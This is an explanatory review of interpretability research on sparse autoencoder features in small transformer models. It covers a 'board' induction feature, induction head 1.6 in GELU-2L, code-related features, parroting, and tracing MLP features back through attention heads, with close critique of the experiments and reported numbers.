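In the first line, an opening quotation mark comes before "board", and `__on` comes before "Board". The quotation mark and `__on` recur in every later line, so either could count as a match. But in the second line, "onChallengeAdd" appears just before `__on`, so "Challenge" is a much better prediction than "Board". In the third line, the most recent opening quotation mark came before "on", not "board". Accidental matches like these are probably common in code, where the same punctuation comes before many different names.

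This explanation of the misses is reasonable, but it narrows the label. The proxy marks places where an earlier "A board" makes "board" a candidate, while the feature seems to fire only where "board" is a strong candidate. Kissane and colleagues didn't write a proxy for the narrower condition, and they knew the hypothesis when they judged the 68 cases. They also don't state how many tokens the proxy marked, so it is hard to tell whether 68 misses is a lot. It would be 3.4% of 2,000 marked tokens, but about a third of 200.

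Some misses could be due to feature absorption, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) discusses. In feature absorption, a general feature, such as one for mathematics, fails to fire because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires instead. The penalty on activations makes this more likely. If the dictionary had a separate feature for "board" after "chalk", for example, the general "board" feature might not fire there. This wouldn't be visible in the text, so checking it would require looking at which other features were active on the 68 tokens.

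The correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy, over a million tokens, was 0.50. That sounds mediocre for a well-tested label, but the proxy is either on or off while the activation varies in strength, so even a perfect match would score below 1. If a rare feature fired on exactly the tokens that the proxy marks, with mean strength $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the correlation would be about

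$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}}$$

When $s$ equals $m$, the correlation is 0.71. The actual correlation of 0.50 therefore reflects real disagreement, flaws in the proxy and ordinary variation in strength, but it doesn't alone show how much each contributes.

### Two rival labels

Kissane and colleagues also tried to refute their label by testing two broader ones. The first was that the feature responds to induction in general, whatever the next token. They fed the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, and recorded the feature's activation at every position. Every token in the repeat has an earlier copy with a known successor, so a general induction feature should fire throughout the repeat. This feature fired only where induction predicted "board". The result also counts against the hypothesis that the feature fires on any repeated token once "board" has appeared,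 because such a feature would have fired at many positions in the repeat.

Under the second rival label, the feature would fire whenever the model confidently predicts "board" as the next word, whatever the reason. The researchers tested this with prompts in which the model confidently predicts "board" even though the word hasn't appeared earlier. One prompt describes a student in a classroom running her fingernails over a "chalk" and ends there. The feature did not fire, but it did when they changed the prompt to mention a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

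This second test is particularly informative because "board" is the obvious next token in both versions, but only the second version contains an earlier copy of it. A rater who looked only at the tokens the feature raises could not have distinguished between the two labels. The evidence comes from a few hand-written prompts, but the million-token comparison with the proxy covers ordinary text.

### What the feature does to the prediction

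This feature's highest logit weight is for "board". To test whether the model uses the feature to predict that token, Kissane and colleagues ablated it on every example that activated it in 10 million tokens. They found that 82% of the total increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token. This is good evidence about what the feature is for, but the percentage doesn't show how large the increase was.

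The logit weights leave out any effect the feature has through the final MLP. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* measures that effect separately by removing the feature from the MLP's input while keeping its direct path to the logits, and then doing the reverse. Removing the direct path raised the loss more often and by larger amounts, and 84% of the increase came from tokens where "board" was correct, compared with 55% when the path through the MLP was removed. The logit weights are therefore a good guide to this feature. Its smaller effect through the MLP is less clear, and the paper doesn't investigate it further.

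### Where the feature comes from

Next, the researchers used direct feature attribution (DFA) to work backwards from the feature to the heads. Write $c_{k,t}$ for the amount that head $k$ contributes to the feature on token $t$. The head's share is

$$\frac{\sum_t c_{k,t}^2}{\sum_j \sum_t c_{j,t}^2}$$

where the sums run over 10 million tokens and all eight heads. Kissane and colleagues call this the fraction of variance explained. For head 1.6, it was 94%.

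They confirmed that 1.6 is an induction head by checking its attention on repeated random tokens. In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda scored the heads of about 40 open models the same way. The score is continuous, so the cut-off for calling a head an induction head is a convention. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) sets it at 0.3 and computes the score from 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. In GELU-2L, head 1.4 also gets a partial score, so 1.6 may not be the only head in its layer that does some induction.

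An induction head could still write this feature in some other way, so the researchers split the contributions to the feature by source token. Earlier "board" tokens accounted for most of the variance, and for over 99.9% when the feature's activation was above 5. Head 1.6 also attended mostly to "board" tokens when the feature was active. This supports the claim that the head copies "board" to produce the feature, at least when the feature is strongly active.

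The researchers traced the feature back one more layer in a single example. The original text contained "motherboard" followed later by "mother", and changing "motherboard" to "chalkboard" removed the match. They then copied the output of one layer 0 head at a time between the two runs, at the position of the first "board". Copying from the altered run into the original shows whether a head is necessary for the feature, and copying the other way shows whether the head can restore it. The output of head 0.2, which attends to the previous token, was necessary, as the standard account of induction predicts. The researchers did not work out the whole circuit, and one example can't show whether the model always uses the same route.

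### Hundreds of similar features

If "board" has its own induction feature, other tokens probably do too. Kissane and colleagues searched for such features with two heuristics, which they describe as a crude proof of concept.

The selection rule uses only the autoencoder's weights. It selects every feature with a head attribution score of at least 0.6 for head 1.6, which gives 586 features. It misses induction features that other heads write or share, such as any from head 1.4.

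The behaviour rule tests each feature on text:

1. Take the token with the highest logit weight for the feature, and call it B.
2. Draw a random sample of 200 texts that contain B.
3. Find the pairs "A B" in each text, where A is whatever token comes just before B. The first time a given pair occurs, the feature should not fire on A.
4. Each later time the same pair occurs, the feature should fire on A.
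5. The feature passes if its induction pass rate is above 60%.

If the "board" feature performs induction, then in a text that contains "chalkboard" twice, it should be inactive on the first "chalk" and active on the second. Checking the first "chalk" distinguishes an induction feature from one that fires before every "board", whether or not the token is copied from earlier in the text.

The definition of the pass rate is slightly ambiguous. Kissane and colleagues first describe it as the proportion of texts that satisfy both conditions, but then define it as the proportion of later pairs on which the feature fires. If a text has four later pairs and the feature fires on three, the whole text fails under the first definition but contributes three successes out of four under the second. The second definition also doesn't penalize firing on the first A.

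The rule covers only each feature's top token, the one with the highest logit weight, and only the positions just before it, so a feature can pass even if it also fires in many other places. The rule doesn't use source tokens, so it can't confirm that the head copied B from earlier in the text. It also requires the same A each time, so a feature that copied B after a similar but different token would fail. A feature that fails does not behave like exact induction for its top token, but it may still copy in other cases.

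Of the 586 selected features, 450 passed (77%). For comparison, the researchers ran the rule on 500 features with less than 10% of their attribution in head 1.6, and only 3 passed (0.6%). The large gap makes it very unlikely that most of the 450 passed by chance. But this was an easy control, since many features from other heads wouldn't be expected to fire just before their top token. A harder control would use features that predict a particular token without copying it. Kissane and colleagues expect their method to produce many false positives and false negatives.

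The researchers describe the family as about 5% of the live features. That matches the 586 candidates, while the 450 that passed are closer to 3.6%. If each of the 450 predicts a different token, they cover less than 1% of the model's vocabulary. They point out that having one feature per token would take around 50,000 features for this family alone. A dictionary of 16,384 can't hold them all, so most tokens may have no separate induction feature.

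### A feature that several heads write

The "board" feature is unusually simple because one head supplies nearly all of it, while many features in the same layer depend on several heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly describes induction heads as parts of wider circuits in which features interact across layers.

Kissane and colleagues studied one shared feature in detail, the "Which" feature, which makes the model more likely to predict a question mark. It is a non-induction feature, since it can predict a question mark that hasn't appeared before. Its proxy marks the first ten tokens after "Which", stopping early at punctuation. As with "board", the proxy fits only the strong activations well. All the false positives at activations between 2 and 4 came from questions with a lower-case "which", so the error was in the proxy.

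The three heads that contribute most all draw mainly on "Which" tokens, but not in quite the same way. In one text with two such tokens, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* therefore leaves open whether the heads share a single feature or write slightly different ones that the autoencoder has merged. Sharing a feature might provide redundancy. If each head has several roles, another role may sometimes interfere with this one, but probably not in every head at once.

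The "Which" feature also differs from "board" in where it comes from in layer 0. The important component was the MLP at the position of "Which", rather than a previous-token head. The researchers applied a separate autoencoder to the MLP's output there and found one feature that stood out. Its top examples suggest that it simply marks the token "Which", so the heads in layer 1 appear to carry forward the fact that the question began with this word.

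Non-induction features don't always need several heads, however. Another feature in the layer fires throughout texts about pets and makes words such as "dog" and "canine" more likely. Head 1.1 contributes most to it and attends heavily to earlier words about pets. Words from a hand-made list of pet terms account for over 90% of the variance in the feature's activation when it is above 2. The head uses these words to identify the topic and doesn't need a repeated A-B pair.

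## Three code features in an induction head: punctuation, underscores and variable names

Head 1.6 of GELU-2L writes the "board" feature and hundreds more like it. But 136 of the 586 features that lie mainly in this head failed the behaviour rule for induction, so the head may also do something else. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* investigates this by deleting the head and examining features that seem to depend on it but aren't induction features. It describes three such features, all related to code. One seems to predict punctuation, another underscores in variable names, and the third the variable names themselves.

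The researchers tested these three features much less thoroughly than "board". Their results are good evidence that the head matters for predicting code, but don't show whether the features are separate from copying.

### Deleting the head

The researchers ran the model on 5,120 random texts, once normally and once with head 1.6 mean-ablated, and compared which autoencoder features were active. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average, so the head adds the same vector at every position in every text.

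The effect on any one feature is simple arithmetic. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so ablating head 1.6 leaves the outputs of the other seven unchanged. Before negative results become zero, the activation of feature $i$ changes from $f_i^{\text{pre}}$ to

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} - w_{i,6}^\top (z_6 - \bar z_6)$$

where $z_6$ is the head's output on this token, $\bar z_6$ is its average output and $w_{i,6}$ is the head's slice of the encoder weights. Suppose head 1.6 contributes +1.8 to a feature on some token and +0.2 on average, the other heads together contribute +0.1, and the bias is −0.5. The activation is normally 1.4. With the head ablated, the sum is −0.2 and the feature turns off. The comparison is therefore a version of DFA by head, with the head's average contribution as the baseline.

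Of the 450 features that had passed both induction heuristics, 443 turned off. The researchers had selected those features for lying mainly in head 1.6, so this result is reassuring but unsurprising. They don't define "turned off". A feature whose activation fell from 5 to 0.1 would still be active, while one that fell from 0.1 to zero would not.

### Choosing the three features

The researchers write that they next gathered features outside the induction family that "most frequently fired when the head was ablated". They probably mean features that fired often in the normal run and turned off when they ablated the head, since their conclusion that head 1.6 is responsible for the behaviour makes sense only in that case. Taken literally, the phrase describes features that kept firing without the head, which would suggest they didn't need it. The researchers give no counts for the three features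 with and without the head that would confirm which reading is right.

| Feature | Label: what comes next | Tokens on which it fired | Induction pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6693 | Specific punctuation in code | 1,263 | 1.45% |
| 4635 | An underscore in code, particularly in a variable name | 1,246 | 3.70% |
| 12200 | A variable name in code | 720 | 0.00% |

If each of the 5,120 texts was 128 tokens long, like the autoencoder's training texts, the sample had about 655,000 tokens, of which about 131,000 were Python. Features 6693 and 4635 would then fire on roughly one Python token in 100, and feature 12200 on one in 180, assuming that they never fire on web text. These features are fairly common for a dictionary of this size, which is expected because the researchers looked for those that fired most often. They present the three as examples and don't say how many others they found, so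 we can't tell from this result how much of what the head does is something other than induction.

The researchers also don't say whether the three belong to the 136 features that lie mainly in head 1.6 but failed the behaviour rule. Knowing this would be useful because a feature can turn off under ablation even if the head supplies only part of it. In the example above, the feature rose above zero only with head 1.6's contribution. If two other heads had each contributed +0.3 instead of the +0.1, the feature would have stayed on without head 1.6, even though that head's contribution was the same.

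The labels come from reading the features' dashboards, and some are more precise than others. "An underscore comes next" is easy to test, but "specific punctuation" isn't until someone lists the marks. In Python, a colon at the end of a function definition, a closing bracket and the full stop in `self.name` have little in common beyond being punctuation. A feature that made all three more likely would be doing something different from one that made only the colon more likely.

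### The loss with and without the head

As a check, the researchers measured the mean loss on the tokens where each feature fires. They did this for the intact model, with head 1.6 mean-ablated, and with head 1.0 mean-ablated as a control. Each change in this table is the ablated loss minus the intact loss.

| Feature | Intact | Head 1.6 ablated | Change | Head 1.0 ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
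| 6693 (punctuation) | 0.3644 | 0.4769 | +0.1125 | 0.4016 | +0.0372 |
| 4635 (underscores) | 0.5282 | 0.8423 | +0.3141 | 0.5578 | +0.0296 |
| 12200 (variable names) | 0.2648 | 0.7723 | +0.5075 | 0.2634 | −0.0014 |

Some of the loss changes printed in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* don't match the losses it reports, though none of these errors affects the argument. For feature 4635, it gives +0.3041 for head 1.6 and +0.0195 for head 1.0, both about 0.01 too low. The printed intact loss of 0.5282 is probably a misprint for 0.5382, which would make both changes correct apart from rounding. For feature 12200 and head 1.0, it gives −0.0024, but the losses differ by −0.0014.

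An average loss of 0.2648 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 0.77. On the tokens where feature 12200 fires, ablating head 1.6 reduces this to 0.46. The same ablation lowers the probability from just under 0.6 to 0.43 for underscores and from 0.69 to 0.62 for punctuation.

For variable names, ablating the control head, 1.0, makes almost no difference, so the effect of ablating head 1.6 isn't just the result of removing any head. For underscores, ablating head 1.6 has at least ten times the effect of ablating head 1.0. The contrast is weakest for punctuation, where ablating head 1.0 does a third as much damage as ablating head 1.6, so those predictions may depend on several heads.

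Layer 1 is the last layer, so no later head can move information between positions. Head 1.6 can therefore affect the prediction at a token only through what it writes at that token. In an early layer of a deep model, part of the damage might have come from changes at other positions.

The model's predictions depend on head 1.6 at the tokens where the three features fire. But this doesn't show that the features cause the effect or that their labels are correct.

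### What else the ablation removes

Ablating head 1.6 removes everything the head writes that varies with the text, and a single feature may be a small part of that. Some of the other features that fire alongside feature 12200 could be ordinary induction features. Consider this invented example:

```python
user_name = load(request)
if user_
```

The next token is probably "name". If feature 12200 fires on the last underscore because it falls partway through a variable name, a second feature that predicts "name" by induction could fire there too, since "_" came before "name" in the first line. Ablating the head would remove both features, so the loss would rise and the table would look the same even if feature 12200 had no effect.

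The intact model's low loss makes this plausible. Programmers can call a variable almost anything, so a new name is hard to predict. Yet where feature 12200 fires, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 0.77. A small two-layer model could do that by copying a name that appeared earlier, or by predicting a conventional name such as "self", the first parameter in almost every Python method definition. The loss figures don't distinguish between these cases, but the large effect of ablating an induction head fits copying well.

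Mean ablation could also raise the loss by removing a general signal that the text is code. If the researchers averaged the head's output over texts from the usual mixture, four-fifths of the average comes from web pages. Replacing the head's output on a Python token with that average might lead the model to give more probability to English words. The loss would then rise at underscores, brackets and variable names, even if the head contributed nothing specific to any of them.

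The table covers only positions where the features fire, so a comparison with other Python tokens would help. If ablating head 1.6 also raised the loss by about 0.3 on ordinary Python tokens, the result for underscores would not be evidence of anything specific to feature 4635. The researchers also don't explain why they chose head 1.0 as the control, and a control head that has little effect anywhere would make head 1.6 look more important by comparison. The later test of head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small by Kissane and colleagues had a better design, because it compared every head in the layer.

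The averages may also hide a good deal of variation between tokens. Feature 12200 fired on 720 tokens, so a mean increase of 0.51 is a total of about 365. That total could come from a moderate increase on every token, or from an increase of 3.65 on each of 100 tokens and none on the other 620. If those 100 were places where a name recurs after the same token as before, nearly all of the damage would come from losing induction.

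### What a low pass rate rules out

The researchers call the three features "manifestly not induction behaviors" because all three scored so low on the behaviour rule. They attribute the percentages to the selection rule, but they must mean the behaviour rule, because the selection rule uses only the decoder weights and gives one answer per feature.

All three features are far below the 60% threshold, which is fair evidence that they don't perform exact induction for their top tokens, but much weaker evidence that they are unrelated to copying.

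One problem with the rule is that it samples 200 texts containing the top token from data that is four-fifths web text. If the top token of feature 12200 were "name", many of the 200 texts would be English prose about people's names. A feature specific to Python wouldn't fire there, so its pass rate would fall even if it did perfect induction in code. The same applies to feature 6693, because brackets, colons and full stops are common in prose. Underscores are rarer outside code, so the result for feature 4635 is probably the least affected.

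The rule also tests only one token per feature. That suited "board", which has one obvious token, but a label such as "variable names" covers thousands. A feature always has the same direction, so it can't directly raise "width" in one text and "height" in another. But when head 1.6 copies "width", "height" or "depth", the vectors it writes may share a component, roughly "part of a Python name". The autoencoder has too few features to give every token its own induction feature, so learning this component would help it reconstruct many names with a single feature. Feature 12200 could be that feature. It would then fire whenever the head copied a variable name and turn off when the head was removed, yet still score close to 0% on the test.

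A head can also copy without an exact match:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height
```

The token "return" doesn't appear earlier in this snippet, so exact induction has nothing to match when the model has to predict "width" after it. Attending to the names in brackets and copying one of them would still help. A feature involved in this copying would be a non-induction feature by the A-B definition, but it would be closer to induction than to a rule of Python syntax.

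The two definitions of the pass rate also lead to opposite conclusions about feature 4635 and its label. Suppose its top token is an underscore and it fires before every underscore in a variable name. If a text passes only when the feature does not fire the first time a pair occurs, the feature would fail almost every text, so 3.70% is about what we would expect from the label. But if the pass rate is the proportion of later pairs on which the feature fires, it would score close to 100%, and 3.70% would mean that it does not fire before about 96% of repeated underscores.

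The researchers say they verified that the features "did not fire on subsequent 'AB' patterns", which fits the second definition, but they report the results as percentages of "samples", which fits the first. Percentages of 200 texts would be multiples of 0.5%, and neither 1.45% nor 3.70% is. The smallest counts that give those percentages are 1 in 69 and 1 in 27, so the researchers must have either left some texts out or counted pairs instead.

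Even under the second definition, the label might be partly right. Another feature could specialise in repeated underscores, leaving feature 4635 to fire before underscores in new names. Its label should then be something like "an underscore comes next in a name that hasn't appeared yet". This would be better evidence for a non-induction role than anything in the loss table, because the feature would be active where exact induction can't help. Sorting a few dozen of the feature's activating examples by whether the name had appeared before would be enough to find out.

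### The parallel with parroting

The researchers say their result mirrors one in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), which also finds an induction head with a second behaviour. But that second behaviour is another kind of copying, which weakens the parallel.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, trained on web pages. Its heads 1.5 and 1.6 both do induction. This head 1.6 is unrelated to the one in GELU-2L. The researchers used path patching to test explanations of the two heads.

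1. State which routes through the model matter for a behaviour, for example the route from the previous-token head to the keys of the induction heads.
2. Run the model on a real text, but feed every other route with values from a different text.
3. Measure the absolute change in loss on each token and average it. If the explanation is complete, the change should be zero.
4. Divide by the change that results from treating all routes through the induction heads as unimportant, and subtract the result from one. This gives the proportion explained.

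The simplest account of induction explained only 28.2%. Including layer 0 heads that pass on the current token raised this to 48.6%. This refinement changes only how the account describes information reaching the induction heads, whose role stays the same. Allowing matches of up to three tokens raised the figure to 55.2%.

They then looked for tokens where the explanation still failed. Without the routes through head 1.5 that the explanation had left out, the model got worse at predicting words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text, even where no matching token came before them. They proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which treats a token's appearance as evidence that it will appear again. Whereas the key at a token in induction depends on what came before it, the key in parroting depends on the token itself, and the head attends more to the kinds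 of token that tend to recur. The same value and output matrices can do the copying in both cases.

To test this, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the unexplained effect separately on text where induction helps and on text where parroting (copying any earlier token) helps. The explanation left 24% of the effect unexplained on the first kind of text (0.219 out of 0.907) and 54% on the second (0.777 out of 1.444). Adding the routes that parroting needs raised the proportion explained on the full dataset to 73.5%. The attention patterns also showed the head attending to particular tokens regardless of context. More than a quarter remained unexplained, and they say that the heads may have further behaviours.

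This supports the idea that an induction head can help with predictions that the A-B pattern doesn't cover, but not the idea that such a head predicts code syntax. Parroting is a good alternative explanation for the three features in GELU-2L, because underscores, brackets and variable names all tend to recur in Python. A head that copied these tokens because they had appeared before would be useful at these positions, and its features would fail a test that requires the same preceding token.

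If feature 12200 came from parroting, it would still be a non-induction feature under the strict definition, but it would be weaker evidence that the head is polysemantic, which is what the researchers use the three features to show. Induction and parroting are closely related, and one could reasonably describe a head that does both as having a single role, repeating earlier tokens that are likely to come next. Showing that the head has unrelated roles requires at least one feature that predicts something without copying it.

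The later paper by Kissane and colleagues repeats the search for induction features, with the same counts, but leaves out the ablation of head 1.6 and the three code features, so it doesn't provide that case for GELU-2L. Its main evidence for heads with several roles comes from GPT-2 Small. It also cites the path patching work for a different result, that both induction heads can match longer sequences.

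The paper describes heads in GPT-2 Small whose copying is only partly induction. Head 9.9 mostly copies names, "with some induction", and head 8.1 copies prepositions such as "with" and "from". The name features in the later layers greatly raise the logit of a name, and DFA traces them to earlier occurrences of that name. A model trained partly on Python could plausibly have a similar feature for variable names.

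### Experiments that would settle it

The most useful next step would be to find the source tokens with DFA, as in the work on the "board" feature. For feature 12200, the main sources could be earlier occurrences of the name that comes next, which would mean the head is copying. They could also be tokens such as "def", "return" or an equals sign, which would mean the head is using the structure of the code. The researchers note that a better induction test would check the source tokens, but they didn't attempt this during the project.

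DFA could mislead if the value vector at "def" also carried information about its neighbours, so the result would need support from controlled prompts. For the underscore feature, one could end each prompt in "max" and vary the earlier text. Three hypotheses about the feature predict different results:

| Earlier text | Exact induction | Looser copying | Python syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python with `max_depth` | Fires | Fires | Fires |
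| Python with `min_size` but no earlier "max" | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Python without underscores | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| English prose without underscores | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The third row is the important test for a non-induction role that doesn't involve copying. The prompts should use only one-word names before "max", because names such as `minSize` suggest that the programmer doesn't use underscores. Similar prompts would work for a particular punctuation mark, but they would be harder to write for variable names, because one would first have to decide which names count as conventional.

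To measure a feature's effect on the prediction, one would subtract only $f_i d_i$ from the layer's activations and keep the rest, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If removing feature 12200 alone raised the loss by 0.4 at the tokens where it fires, the feature would account for most of the 0.51 increase from ablating the head. An increase of only 0.02 would mean that the head's effect came mainly from something other than this feature. One could also check how much of the increase occurs at tokens that fit the label, as the researchers did for "board".

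Kissane and colleagues ran this kind of test in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts mention two people, repeat one name and leave the model to supply the other, as in a sentence where John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to Mary. Hundreds of layer 5 features fired at the repeated name in at least one prompt. The researchers deleted these features one at a time, and only three of the deletions lowered the model's average preference for the correct name by more than 0.2 logits. Based on their dashboards, these three features appear to track whether the repeated name had earlier come before or after "and".

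They then tested that interpretation without the autoencoder, by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. When the alterations changed the names and their positions but kept their order around "and", the model retained 93% of its preference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they only replaced "and" with "alongside", it retained 43%. An equivalent test for the code features would change the variable names in a Python snippet while keeping its structure, then change the structure while keeping the names.

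Replacing the head's output with its output on another text would also avoid the problem with averages that come mostly from web pages. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give an example using prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to continue a range of numbers after a hyphen. The model normally gives an 88.1% probability that a number comes next. This fell to 82.5% when noise was added to the first number's input to head 5.6 alone, but was 88.0% when the head received a different number instead. The head seems to help the model recognise that there is a number, whatever its value.

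For head 1.6, the replacement could come from a different Python file at a similar place in the syntax. If the loss at variable names rose as much as it does under mean ablation, the head would probably be supplying information about the particular names. If it hardly rose, the head might be supplying only the information that the text is Python or that a name comes next. Running the same swap for all eight heads in the layer, and on Python tokens where none of the three features fires, would provide the missing controls. It would be best to report the distribution of changes as well as the mean because, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn, increases on some examples can cancel decreases on others. Even the near-zero result for head 1.0 could hide real effects.

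None of these experiments would fully explain why head 1.6 attends to one token and not another. HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues describe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, can trace attention back to autoencoder features at the current token and at the earlier one. In GELU-2L, that could show whether the head attends to an earlier variable name because the token before it matches the current token, which would be induction, or because the earlier token looks like a name.

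## Features for Python strings and dictionaries, traced back through the heads that feed them

Autoencoders trained on MLP layers also find code features. Attention heads don't write these features, but they supply part of the MLP's input, so researchers can trace a feature back to the heads and earlier tokens that helped activate it. In early 2024, a group of researchers did this for five features in the small code models. Two of the features concern Python. One, in GELU-1L, fires where a string opens just inside a bracket. The other, in GELU-2L, fires where a dictionary value opens, as in `{'name': '`. For both, the researchers looked at which earlier tokens matter and how their information reaches the feature. That evidence is missing for the three code features tied to head 1.6.

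They picked these two from the first frequently active features by index number, which is arbitrary, and they finished every case they began. They therefore probably didn't choose the features for their neat results, and some of the results are messy.

### Replacing the MLP with a linear approximation

DFA can split an attention feature's activation exactly, but not an MLP feature's, because MLP neurons are non-linear. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its input and applies the GELU function, which hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

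*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that features in the GELU-1L autoencoder rarely depend on a single neuron, so we usually can't trace a feature by reading one neuron's input weights. About 92% of the features that fire at least once in 10,000 tokens are spread over many neurons. For these features, the top ten of the model's 2,048 neurons account for less than 35% of the feature direction's squared length.

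The researchers therefore approximated the MLP with a linear function. Let $x$ be the vector the MLP reads, $u_m$ the input weights of neuron $m$, $b_m$ its bias and $g$ the GELU function. If the autoencoder's encoder gives the neuron weight $w_m$, the feature's raw score, before the autoencoder's bias and the cut at zero, is

$$s(x) = \sum_m w_m\, g(u_m^\top x + b_m)$$

The gradient of this score at a particular input $x_0$ is

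$$n = \sum_m w_m\, g'(u_m^\top x_0 + b_m)\, u_m$$

Near $x_0$, moving the MLP's input in the direction $n$ raises the score fastest. A neuron whose input is well above zero has a slope $g'$ close to 1 and contributes almost fully to $n$, while one well below zero has a slope close to 0 and contributes almost nothing. Suppose a feature gives weight 1 to each of two neurons. If the first neuron's input is +3 on some token and the second's is −3, $n$ is almost exactly the first neuron's input weights. If the inputs are swapped on another token, $n$ is almost exactly the second's. The method's main weakness is that $n$ depends on which example the researcher picks.

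The rest of the procedure uses $n$ as if the MLP were linear.

1. Choose a token on which the feature fires strongly and compute $n$ there.
2. Take the dot product of $n$ with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, $W_E^\top n$. This step is called de-embedding. It estimates how much each token would raise the feature through the direct path, which runs from the current token's embedding straight to the MLP.
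3. For each head, compute $n^\top W_O W_V e_v$ for every token $v$ with embedding $e_v$. This estimates what the head would add to the feature if it attended to that token.
4. On real text, compute $A_{ts}\, n^\top W_O W_V x_s$ to see what the head did add from each earlier position $s$.

The second and third steps cover the whole vocabulary, so they can find tokens that never appear in a dashboard's snippets. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) had already used the same gradient step, but started from a difference between two logits, such as those for "she" and "he".

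### An opening bracket and quotation mark

Feature 8 of the GELU-1L autoencoder fires mainly on the single token `('`. In most of its top snippets, the next token is "django", the name of a Python web framework, and the feature raises the logit of "django" more than that of any other token. A rater who saw only the dashboard would probably label the feature something like "an opening bracket and quotation mark in Python, often before 'django'".

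As expected, de-embedding put `('` at the top of the direct-path list, but the high-scoring tokens also included ह, a Hindi character. To check whether this was a bug, the researchers ran the model on a prompt containing the character. The feature responded to it, though less strongly than to `('`. Nothing in the top snippets had suggested this. The character is presumably rare in a mixture of web text and Python, so sampling weaker activations would probably have missed it too.

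It isn't clear why the feature has this second trigger. The two tokens' embeddings aren't unusually similar, and the researchers found other tokens closer to `('` that don't trigger the feature. They leave open whether the feature is really polysemantic.

The feature's response to the Hindi character could also come from the autoencoder. This autoencoder reads the 2,048 neurons directly, but the MLP then maps them to only 512 numbers. As *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* points out, three-quarters of the dimensions in the neuron activations therefore can't affect the model's output. The autoencoder may be grouping the two tokens by a similarity that doesn't affect the rest of the model. One could test this by removing the part of the activations that the MLP's output matrix discards and checking whether the feature still responds to the Hindi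 character.

The feature's context comes through two heads, 0.0 and 0.3. In one snippet, head 0.0 raised the feature from the tokens `':` and `('`, and head 0.3 raised it from `"}),`, which closes a string, a dictionary and a bracket. The de-embedding lists mostly agree. Head 0.0's top tokens include ones that open strings and lists, along with line breaks followed by spaces. Head 0.3's include many closing marks, such as `')` and `)})`. The heads therefore seem to supply evidence that the text is code, and more specifically that it contains lists or tuples of strings. (A tuple is a fixed sequence of values in round brackets.)

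Induction needs two attention layers and GELU-1L has only one, so these contributions almost certainly come from another mechanism. They are clearer evidence of a non-induction role than any for head 1.6, although here the heads only contribute to a feature that the MLP computes.

A head's de-embedding list can mislead because it doesn't show where the head attends. A lone `'` also scored high for head 0.0, but it contributed little in the snippet. The head's attention score before the softmax was 51.15 for `'` and 63.86 for `':`. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so the attention weight on `':` was about 330,000 times as large. Head 0.3's top token was "Illustration", which had no apparent effect in the first few prompts the researchers tried. They didn't examine why either head attends where it does.

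They checked the approximation against ablation by setting the token embedding or the attention layer's output to zero and measuring the change in the feature, first on the 200 strongest examples and then on 200 spread across the range of activations. For this feature, the changes correlated strongly with the estimates in both sets. This supports the division between the current token and its context, but the division between heads 0.0 and 0.3 depends on the approximation alone.

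A good label for feature 8 should name both the token and the context, since they reach the MLP by different routes. A label that named only `('` would predict equally strong activation when a quotation opens inside a bracket in English prose. The researchers found the same arrangement in a feature unrelated to code, which fires on "is" in texts about theology and politics. The "is" token arrives by the direct path, while head 0.4 responds to words such as "soul", "Divine" and "mythology".

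### The value in a Python dictionary

The GELU-2L feature, coincidentally also numbered 8, comes from an autoencoder on the output of the second and last MLP. It fires on `'` when the previous token is `':`, so in `{'name': 'John'}` it fires on the quotation mark before "John". It raises "Male" and "Female" most, which would fit an entry for a person's gender, and most of its other top tokens begin with a capital letter.

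In a two-layer model, a token can reach the last MLP by several routes. Where a route passes through both MLPs, the researchers approximated each MLP in turn, so errors can build up.

| Route | Tokens with the highest scores | Fit with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Current token directly to the last MLP | Fragments such as "inex" and "immer" | Poor: `'` is 159th of 48,262 |
| Current token through both MLPs | `=”`, `':'` and `="` | Fairly good: these introduce values, though `'` is only 102nd |
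| Head 0.2 to the last MLP | `Î`, `)=\` and `))**(`, followed by `:"` and `:'` | Mixed |
| Head 0.2 through both MLPs | `':` is first, but "perhaps" is fourth | Good, with an odd exception |

The clearest finding is about head 0.2. On a strongly activating example, most of layer 0 attention's contribution came through this head from the `':` just before the quotation mark. The head's attention scores for `':` drop steeply when the `':` is more than one token back. This makes sense because a single quotation mark can open a string, close one or serve as an apostrophe, and the previous token helps the model distinguish these uses.

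Head 0.2 is also the previous-token head in the "board" example, so it feeds both an induction feature and a feature for Python syntax. Input from a previous-token head is therefore not enough to show that a feature performs induction.

Some of the odd tokens in the table also activate the feature, though weakly. The normal sequence, `':` followed by `'`, gave an activation of 4.535. Replacing `':` with `))**(` gave 1.038, and replacing it with "perhaps" gave 0.787, while `Î` didn't activate the feature at all. A rater who read only the top snippets would miss these weaker triggers.

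The direct path is harder to interpret. Averaging the gradient over the 100 strongest examples still gave a list of apparently unrelated fragments, though `'` rose to 87th place. This list and the single-example list shared 119 of their top 200 tokens, so the results depended moderately on the example.

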